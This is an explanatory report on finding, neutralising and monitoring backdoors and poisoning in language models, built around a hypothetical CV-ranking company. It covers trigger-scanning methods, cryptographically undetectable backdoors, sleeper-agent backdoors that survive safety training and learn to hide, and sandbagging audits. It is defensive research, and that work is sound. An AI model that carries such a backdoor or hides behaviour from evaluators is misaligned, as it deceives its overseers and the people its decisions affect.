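where $x$ is the candidate, $P$ is a set of ordinary prompts, and the Greek letters are weights. A low score is suspicious. The three terms are low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, when its output becomes unusually predictable, and when that output differs from its normal answer. The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because part of one is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the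 time.

The team tested models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output and wrongly flagged none of 13 clean ones, although with so few clean models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. It also caught five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two rival scanners on some of the fixed-output models:

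| Model | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did poorly at this even though the team gave it an exact description of what the backdoor did. Both competing methods scored lower than their developers had reported, possibly in part because Microsoft's team chose the models and the attacks, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

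Microsoft's scanner needs the model files but no knowledge of the trigger. The claim that it also needs no knowledge of the malicious behaviour is slightly overstated, because its last step used one test for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. The ranking company would have to design its own test for unfair preferences between CVs. Bullwinkel and colleagues also point out that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match its trigger, but they didn't test this. Microsoft describes the scanner as one layer of defence "rather than a silver bullet".

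Triggers based on meaning are harder to catch. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. In a simplified version of the scanner's first step, they drew 512 samples from the model, and only one was related to the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct such triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Lethe* (2025) describes other attacks that need several triggers in different parts of a prompt or respond to writing style.

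Two scanners from November 2026 show how much detection depends on having another model to compare with. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had no clean reference model. In a test of eight models, it correctly identified all three backdoored ones but marked all five clean ones as "suspicious". In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), a language model read a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. In a small experiment with models of 270 million and 1 billion parameters, it flagged all nine backdoored updates at each size and none of the 27 clean ones. Elsewhere in the study, it had seven misses and 12 false alarms. The ranking company could use this method on its own quarterly updates, but not on the base model, because it has no earlier version of that model.

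### Watching the model in use

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Reese and colleagues report tests on backdoors in 40 language models, in which the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935 at recognising when the backdoor was active. Training these probes required examples with the trigger, which a provider wouldn't have. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which probes trained without knowledge of the trigger exceeded an AUC of 0.99. But even a perfect probe can detect a backdoor only when the trigger is present, so it can flag an active backdoor during use but can't establish before release that a model has none.

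A method called STRIP works without access to a model's internal activity. It mixes an image with other images and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same, since a trigger tends to override everything else in the picture. The ranking company could try something similar by deleting different parts of a highly ranked CV. If deleting all the relevant experience leaves the applicant at the top, but deleting one odd phrase makes them drop, someone should look at that phrase. This requires several extra runs per applicant, and nobody appears to have measured how well it would work for hiring.

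### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better scanners may never solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues, proves two results under standard cryptographic assumptions, which hold that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

The first result covers testers who can only query a model. An attacker can modify any classifier by adding a component that changes the answer when the input contains a valid digital signature. Only the attacker has the private key needed to make signatures, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find a triggering input. However, someone who could read the whole model might notice the signature checker.

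The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but applies only to certain learning methods in which the model computes many random features of each input and training adjusts only how much each feature counts. The attacker secretly replaces the random numbers that define the features with doctored ones that look equally random. No efficient test can tell the resulting model from one trained without the backdoor.

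The paper's conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" means that no detector can catch every possible backdoor. It does not rule out a detector that catches most of the backdoors people actually plant. The second result does not cover large language models trained in the usual way.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison labels has less power. Training on the poisoned labels must teach the model the rule that separates triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn. Experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted this prediction.

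Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule when the defender already has examples of triggered inputs. It does not cover detecting or removing the backdoor. The result would help the ranking company after an incident involving falsified hiring decisions. It does not give the same assurance about the downloaded model, because a malicious supplier can write a backdoor directly into the weights.

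### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, reply to the 2022 result by showing that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. A simplified example gives the idea. Suppose the correct answer $f(x)$ is a weighted sum of the inputs. Then for any $r$,

$$f(x)=f(x+r)-f(r)$$

To check an input $x$ that may contain a trigger, the defender picks a random $r$, runs the model on $x+r$ and $r$ instead of on $x$, and subtracts the second output from the first. If $r$ is random enough, both inputs look random, and the trigger is gone. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. Repeating the process three times and taking the majority answer reduces that to about 0.1%.

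The method needs no access to the weights, but it works only if the true answers follow a known kind of pattern. Nobody knows of such a pattern for whether someone will be a good welder, so the ranking company can't use the method.

### Does removal work?

TrojAI scored removal methods by *fidelity*, which multiplies the proportional fall in attack success rate (ASR) by the share of normal accuracy (ACC) that remains:

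$$\text{Fidelity}=\frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}-\text{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{before}}}\times\frac{\text{ACC}_{\text{after}}}{\text{ACC}_{\text{before}}}$$

If a repair cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. Despite this seemingly good score, the attacker's phrase still works one time in ten.

**Pruning** removes neurons that contribute little on clean data, since some of them may be part of the backdoor. In TrojAI's image-classification test, attacks still succeeded 24% of the time after a simple version of pruning. Accuracy on clean images also fell to 71% in backdoored models and 51% in models without a backdoor, so a provider that pruned as a precaution could badly damage a model that had no backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that an earlier pruning method quickly damaged their traffic-sign classifier.

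**Unlearning** trains the model to give correct answers even when the trigger is present. It can work very well when the defender has reconstructed the trigger. In one TrojAI team's tests on text classifiers, it cut attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%. Selective Amnesia does not require the defender to know the trigger. It trains the model on randomly labelled clean data until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task using a small set of correctly labelled data. Reese and colleagues consider this promising but describe complete removal as unsolved.

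**Further training** on ordinary data is the least dependable method. In Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiment, backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they behaved well on everything the developers tried but still misbehaved when the exact trigger appeared. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that more specialised training has done better in some tests.

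Adversarial training could also make a backdoor harder for a scanner to find, since Microsoft's method works better when the backdoor responds to partial triggers. A provider should therefore scan a downloaded model before trying to repair it, and keep the original file.

A repair can also fail because it covers only one trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could activate the backdoors it studied, so blocking only the known phrase would leave those alternatives working. A probe that recognises the trigger may not show what to repair either. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), some internal features that detected a trigger did not control the resulting behaviour, and researchers had to remove other features to suppress the behaviour.

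### Going back to a clean version

The most reliable remedy is to discard the poisoned model and retrain from a version that predates the attack. This avoids having to prove that a repair worked, but it requires the provider to have kept that version. Wang and colleagues point out that some users have only the infected model, not its original training data, which leaves repair as their only option.

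Suppose someone falsified hiring records in the second quarter, and the ranking company finds out in the fourth. The company can immediately put the first-quarter version back into service. That version will be somewhat out of date, but employers can keep working while the company investigates. If each quarter's training started from the previous quarter's weights, the company must discard every version since the attack. If each quarter's training started from the downloaded model instead, the company must still check whether the later training sets included the falsified records.

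Deleting the falsified records may not be enough, because recruiters spent months choosing from rankings that the poisoned model produced. Those choices are genuine, but the attack influenced them, and retraining on them could bring back part of the attacker's preference through a feedback loop. The company needs its logs to identify which choices recruiters made from the poisoned version's rankings, so that it can exclude or correct them.

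If the downloaded model was poisoned from the start, all the company's own versions are suspect. The company would need an earlier release that it had reason to trust, or a model from another supplier. It should keep its cleaned training data and training code as well as its old weights, so that it can rebuild the system on a new base.

Article 15(5) requires the company to "resolve" attacks where appropriate, which it would struggle to do without an earlier version of the model. An archived version may also contain an unnoticed backdoor, so the company should rescan its archive as scanners improve.

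### What a clean scan lets a provider claim

A clean scan shows only that a named scanner, with stated settings, found no backdoor of the kinds it can detect in a particular file. The provider should record that file's hash. It should also scan the finished product as well as the download, because fine-tuning can itself trigger a backdoor (*You Are the Trigger*, 2026).

The value of a clean scan depends on which backdoors attackers are likely to use. Suppose 1% of comparable models contain a backdoor, and the scanner catches 88% of backdoors without false alarms, as Microsoft's scanner did for those that produce fixed outputs. A clean result then lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.12%. But if half of the backdoors are of kinds the scanner can't detect, the chance falls only to about 0.56%. Nobody knows the real figures, and attackers can choose kinds that public scanners miss.

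The ranking company could fairly tell an authority that it had scanned the model with a suitable tool and found nothing, but it shouldn't describe the model as free of backdoors. Its case would be stronger if it could also show where the model came from, how it watches for strange rankings, and how quickly it could return to an earlier version.

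## Which measurements can show robustness over a system's life?

A clean scan describes one file on one day, but the ranking company releases a new version every quarter. To show that the system stays robust, the company needs repeatable measurements that would give a bad result if something had gone wrong.

### What makes a measurement credible?

Tamponi and colleagues ask for the disturbances to be specified. For a poisoning test, this means stating what the attacker can do, and for a feedback loop, how the system's outputs get back into its data. The table lists this condition and five others, with one way the ranking company could fail each.

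| Condition | How a measurement could fail it |
|---|---|
| It names the attacker or the loop | The company claims "resistance to poisoning" without saying how many records the attacker can change |
| It is able to fail | None of the test CVs in a backdoor test contains a trigger |
| The attacker knows the defence | The filter looks for duplicates, and the company tests it only with duplicates |
| It states its uncertainty | The company reports "no failures" without the number of tests |
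| It doesn't depend on the system's own outputs | The company scores the ranking against choices that recruiters made after seeing it |
| The company repeats it after changes | The company still quotes its release tests four versions later |

Published research often falls short too. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*. Only about 58% considered an adaptive attacker, and over 73% of the defences had been tested on one of two small, easy image datasets. The team then reran a selection of the defences. On a much larger image dataset, only one kept attack success at or below 1% while the model stayed usable. The others either let the attack through or ruined the model's accuracy. One defence that passed a hard test still let the simple BadNets attack succeed 93.8% of the time.

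The ranking company should therefore test any defence in its own pipeline.

### Planting known poison in a copy

The most direct test is a drill. The company copies its whole pipeline, and someone outside the team that runs the filters slips doctored records into the copy. The team then filters, trains and tests as usual. The company never releases the resulting model. It records:

- the share of planted records that the filters caught before training
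- the attack success rate after training, alongside the rate for the same test inputs without the trigger
- accuracy on ordinary applications
- the time until someone noticed the problem
- the time from the alert until a sound version was running again
- the number of false alarms in a second copy with no poison.

Comparison with a model trained without poison matters because a clean model also makes mistakes. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how often an image classifier trained on clean labels gave the attacker's chosen answer by accident. It labelled 6.1% of dog images with the trigger as cats, but only 0.1% of truck images with the trigger as deer. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore be normal for dogs labelled as cats but alarming for trucks labelled as deer.

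Dey and Islam studied an attack that changes 3% of the training labels but none of the images. They tried several ways of finding the false labels, each time retraining the classifier on the data that remained. A better detection score did not always produce a safer model. On the dog pictures, one method scored higher than another at spotting false labels, but after retraining, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often with that method as with the other. The company should therefore judge a filter by the retrained model, even though retraining takes longer than counting the records caught.

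The experiment also gives a good reason to check data with a model that was not trained on it. One check looked for pictures whose labels differed from those of similar pictures. When it used the poisoned classifier to measure similarity, its AUC was 0.546, barely better than guessing. With a public image model that had not been trained on the labels, its AUC was 0.967. The ranking company could likewise use a separate text model to find similar CVs with different hiring decisions. However, these results come from one small image collection, and an adaptive attacker evaded the best-performing family of checks before any other.

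A drill measures detection only if the team doesn't know what to look for. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team tried to identify models trained to underperform on purpose. Several techniques looked promising, but the team tried them only after learning which models were which, and considers the results weak evidence that the techniques would have worked in the blind test. People can't repeat such a test once they know the answers, as *AuditBench* (2026) points out, although AI agents can stand in for them. The ranking company should change the person who plants the poison each time, and sometimes use an outsider.

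### What do zero failures prove?

Suppose the company runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001$$

so the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. A handy shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives almost the same number of tests, 2,995, for this bound.

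The bound applies only to inputs like those tested. If a backdoor's trigger phrase appears in one CV in a million, a random sample of 3,000 CVs has about a 0.3% chance of containing it. The bound would still be correct, since the system fails on far fewer than 0.1% of ordinary applications. But an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every CV they send, and the failure rate for those CVs could be 100%.

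The tests must also be independent. If the company made its 3,000 CVs by lightly rewording 100 originals, it has learned less than the number suggests. Kaur gives a standard correction for $n$ tests in groups of $m$, where $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are:

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of 30 and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the 3,000 CVs count as only about 770 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 0.4%. This is an approximation, and Kaur recommends a more careful model for formal reports.

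### What does finding every planted backdoor prove?

The same reasoning gives a lower bound on a scanner's detection rate. If the true rate were $\theta$, the scanner would find all 30 planted backdoors with probability $\theta^{30}$. Setting this to 5% gives $\theta=0.05^{1/30}\approx 0.905$, so a perfect score supports a detection rate of at least about 90%. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) gives the general formula, the Clopper–Pearson limit, which also covers imperfect scores.

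| Backdoors planted | Backdoors found | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | At least 74% |
| 30 | 29 | At least 85% |
| 30 | 30 | At least 90% |
| 59 | 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | 299 | At least 99% |

The 90% figure applies only to the kind of backdoor the company planted. If all 30 responded to a fixed phrase, the result doesn't show how well the company would detect a backdoor that responds to a writing style. Planting six backdoors of each of five kinds would test a wider range, but detecting all six of one kind supports a detection rate of only about 61% for that kind.

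The company should also run the scanner on clean models. Suppose it flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. A clean result then cuts the odds of a backdoor to a ninth. If the scanner flags 85% of clean models instead, a clean result cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur uses the same pairs of numbers to argue that a high success rate on bad models does not by itself make a test informative.

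### Why agreement with recruiters is a misleading score

For feedback loops, the obvious measurement is also the worst. The ranking company has plenty of data on whether recruiters choose the applicants it ranks highly. Suppose recruiters who decide for themselves agree with the system a share $a$ of the time, and that recruiters simply copy it in a share $c$ of cases. The company will measure an agreement rate of

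$$c+(1-c)\,a$$

If $a$ is 70%, the measured rate is 70% when recruiters never copy, 85% when they copy half the time and 94% when they copy 80% of the time, even though the ranking is no better.

A comparison group, a random share of cases handled without the system's influence, separates the two effects. The company computes a ranking for every vacancy but hides it from recruiters for a random 10% of them. If agreement is 85% where recruiters see the ranking and 70% where they don't, then $c=(0.85-0.70)/(1-0.70)$, or one half. The company can track $c$ each quarter.

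The assignment has to be random. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) stresses that a developer can't just use people who received a risk score but no treatment. Similarly, recruiters who choose not to open the ranking may differ from those who do, so their decisions are a poor substitute for those of a randomly assigned group.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' main example is a score that helps doctors decide which pregnant women should take aspirin to prevent pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Retraining on women who took aspirin because of the score would bias it, as with the intensive-care model. A comparison group avoids this, but its members go without the score and may get worse care. The team argues that without such a group the score becomes inaccurate for everyone. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove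 that the total cost grows no faster than $N^{2/3}$ for a population of $N$, so ten times as many patients means at most about 4.6 times the cost. This is a strong argument about the total, but the women in the group may still get worse care, which makes withholding the score from them much harder to justify than hiding a ranking from recruiters.

### How large should the comparison group be?

A common rule gives the number of cases needed in each of two equal groups, where $p$ is the expected rate and $d$ is the difference to detect:

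$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The factor of 16 gives about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If about half of interviewed applicants turn out to be suitable and the company wants to detect a difference of five percentage points, it needs $16\times0.5\times0.5/0.05^2=1{,}600$ interviews per group. Detecting a difference half that size would take four times as many interviews.

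Suppose recruiters interview 2,000 of each quarter's 10,000 applicants. Hiding the ranking for 10% of vacancies gives 200 comparison interviews per quarter, so reaching 1,600 would take two years. The company actually needs only about 890, because the other group is nine times larger and its average is therefore more precise. But interviews for the same vacancy tend to have similar results, which raises the number needed. With five interviews per vacancy and a $\rho$ of 0.1, the company needs about 1,250 comparison interviews, which would take just over six quarters.

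By its fourth retraining, the company will have 800 comparison interviews, enough to detect a difference of about six points. It should calculate this before release and, if a six-point difference would be unacceptable, hide the ranking more often from the start.

### Independent labels and subgroup errors

A comparison group still leaves out people whom no recruiter would interview. To find out whether the system is wrong about them, the company could draw a random sample from all applicants each quarter and pay experienced recruiters to judge their CVs. These reviewers shouldn't see the ranking or the employer's decision. Two people should judge each CV separately, because frequent disagreement would mean the labels are too noisy to detect small changes. Their judgement of a CV doesn't prove that someone can do the job.

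The company should then run every version of the system on the same labelled cases. If it tested each version on different applicants, it couldn't easily tell a worse model from a harder sample.

An overall average can hide a feedback loop that affects only one group. Suppose career changers make up 5% of suitable applicants, and the system goes from missing 20% of them to missing 40%. The overall miss rate rises by only one point, and a small improvement for everyone else could cancel that out. The company needs a separate miss rate for each group that a loop might plausibly harm. It also needs to compare each rate with the release version as well as the previous one, because a limit of three points per quarter, checked only against the previous version, would allow a rise of 12 points in a year.

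Small groups are hard to measure. With only 60 suitable career changers in the sample, the smallest difference the rule above could detect is about 26 points when the miss rate is near 50%. The company may have to give such groups a larger share of the sample than they have of the applicants.

### Testing a loop before release

Before release, no recruiter has used the system, so the company has to simulate the feedback loop. It can assign an assumed suitability to each applicant in its archive, let simulated recruiters copy the ranking in 0%, 50% or 80% of cases, and retrain the system four times on their choices. If errors for career changers grow only when copying reaches 80%, the company knows to watch the copying rate after release. The results depend heavily on the assumptions about recruiters, so the company should rerun the simulation once it has measured $c$ in the comparison group.

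A small trial with real people can replace some of the assumptions. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes assigning predictions to cases at random and checking whether the outcomes differ. This can be done before anyone trains a model. The ranking company could show recruiters old applications in a random order, describe it as a ranking, and explain the trial afterwards. If the recruiters choose more people from the top, the position alone is influencing them.

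### What can drift monitoring detect?

Labels arrive slowly in hiring, because employers may need months to find out whether a recruit was a good choice. Drift monitoring gives an earlier signal by comparing new data with a reference set, such as the applications from before release. One common measure, the population stability index, divides a feature such as age into ranges and computes

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (a_i-b_i)\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

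where $b_i$ is the share of the reference data in range $i$ and $a_i$ is the share of the new data. A common rule raises an alarm above 0.2.

Small batches set off this alarm by chance. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, and on 1.6 days on average with 200. This is partly because, with ten ranges and $n$ new cases, random variation alone produces an average index of about $9/n$, which is 0.18 for 50 cases and 0.045 for 200. The ranking company receives about 110 applications a day, so it should compare weekly batches.

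Checking more features produces more false alarms. Fourteen independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 51% chance of producing at least one. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence before each check raises an alarm. Singh reports that this reduced false alarms but made real changes harder to detect. However, the paper's detailed counts show the same number of false alarms with and without the remedy.

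A detector that rarely raises an alarm may be missing real drift. One method in Singh's tests almost never raised a false alarm, but it also missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced. The company should therefore add a known change to a copy of its data and check that the detector raises an alarm. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025) adapts control charts from manufacturing to cases where true labels arrive late. These charts raise an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range.

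Drift monitoring is nearly useless for detecting a rare trigger. Ten doctored CVs among 10,000 change the share in any category by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within random variation. Drift monitoring can also miss a feedback loop that has settled, because the data have stopped changing. An alarm may also have a harmless cause, such as school leavers applying in summer. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a method for working out whether a model caused the drift, which could help where a comparison group is impractical.

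### When should the company test again?

A fixed schedule alone is a poor guide to when to test, since a supplier can replace a model the day after a quarterly test. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) count further training as a substantial change that requires new evidence. Punzi and colleagues also include questions about smaller changes, such as software library updates, and about use outside the intended purpose, such as screening executives with a system designed to screen engineers.

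| Event | What the ranking company should repeat |
|---|---|
| Any retraining | Subgroup errors, a backdoor scan and the fixed set of labelled cases |
| A new base model, adapter or compression method | All model tests, including the planted backdoors |
| A new data source, or a new way to submit applications | The poisoning drill, using that route |
| A change to the software that reads CVs | Tests on the fixed set, to see whether scores have moved |
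| A new country, language or type of job | Accuracy and subgroup tests on applications from there |
| A sharp rise in how often recruiters copy the ranking | The loop simulation and independent labels |
| An incident, an unexplained alarm or a newly published attack | The tests that should have caught it, after improving them |

The company should decide in advance which result would stop a release, because neither the Act nor the draft cybersecurity standard is likely to give a threshold for a hiring product.

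### The ranking company's evidence file

The following file is hypothetical. It starts at release and ends with the fourth retraining.

| Version | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Recorded the base model's hash, scanned it, and tried the scanner on 30 backdoored and 30 clean copies | The scanner found all 30 backdoors with no false alarms, and the real model scanned clean |
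| First retraining | Planted 50 doctored CVs in a copy of the pipeline | The filter caught 44, and the phrase had no measurable effect |
| Second retraining | Repeated the drill with someone who knew how the filter worked | The filter caught nine, and the phrase lifted 58% of weak CVs into the top tenth, against 4% without it |
| Third retraining | Capped each source at 20 applications, switched to a new base model, and repeated the scans and the drill | The scans gave the same results as at release, and the phrase worked on 7% of 200 weak CVs, against 4% without it |
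| Fourth retraining | Analysed a year of comparison data and 400 independently labelled career changers | Interviewees were suitable 51% of the time with the ranking and 49% without it, but misses among career changers had risen from 22% at release to 31% |

The second drill was the most useful because without it, the company would have relied on a filter that worked only against someone who didn't know about it. With 200 CVs, the later gap between 7% and 4% is too small to distinguish from chance, so the cap probably helped a great deal but may not have removed the effect completely.

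| Risk | Claim | Evidence | Gap | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | One outside source is unlikely to plant a phrase that works reliably | The third drill; staff noticed the effect in nine days and restored a clean version in four hours | Several agencies working together, or an employee who edits decisions | Falsify decisions in the next drill, and require a second person to approve edits |
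| Model poisoning | The company found no fixed-phrase backdoor in this file | A clean scan, by a scanner that finds at least about 90% of such backdoors | Other kinds of trigger, and the supplier's unseen training data | Ask the supplier for records, and rescan when better tools appear |
| Feedback loop | Showing the ranking has not made interviewees much less suitable overall | A year of comparison interviews | The test could miss a difference below about six points, and results for career changers are getting worse | Hold back the fourth retrained version, correct the training data, and interview more career changers |

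The file doesn't show that the system has performed consistently for everyone. Nolte and colleagues note that the Act doesn't define "consistent", so the company had to set its own limit. Before release, it decided to block any new version that raised any group's misses by more than five points. The new version raised them by nine points for career changers, so employers keep the third retrained version while the company works on the problem. If that version also exceeds the limit, the company has to return to an earlier one.

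### Can an assurance case become paperwork?

An assurance case is a file that connects claims to evidence through an explicit argument. It is called a safety case when the claim is about safety. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965. Critics warn that such a case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made, or into a document that goes unused after release. The paper also discusses Greenblatt, who criticizes safety cases for advanced AI and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

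This objection has a psychological side. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes building a safety case as motivated reasoning, because the developer starts with the conclusion it wants. A developer might unintentionally choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal the problem. The ranking company could do this by repeating its first drill, which the filter passed easily.

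Feakins and colleagues reply that these are faults of badly made cases. They say a proper case is developed from the design stage until the system is retired, with evidence about risks collected along the way. They compare this with aircraft, whose safety depends on engineering decisions throughout development as well as on test flights. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues build counter-claims into their cases and expect some attacks to succeed, so they revise the argument when a new attack appears.

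The reply is convincing only if someone has the authority and motivation to find fault with the safety case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers of a case by Google DeepMind, an AI developer, found an under-specified main claim and evaluations that only weakly supported it. They judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, which are stricter than those for research. One of their concerns applies directly to backdoors: the tests measured behaviour on particular tasks, but the claim was that something was absent inside the model.

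A small company may not be able to afford an outside review every quarter. It could pay for one at release and after each change of base model, and assign an employee to challenge the claims in the file between reviews. That employee should be able to delay a release and shouldn't report to someone whose bonus depends on that release.
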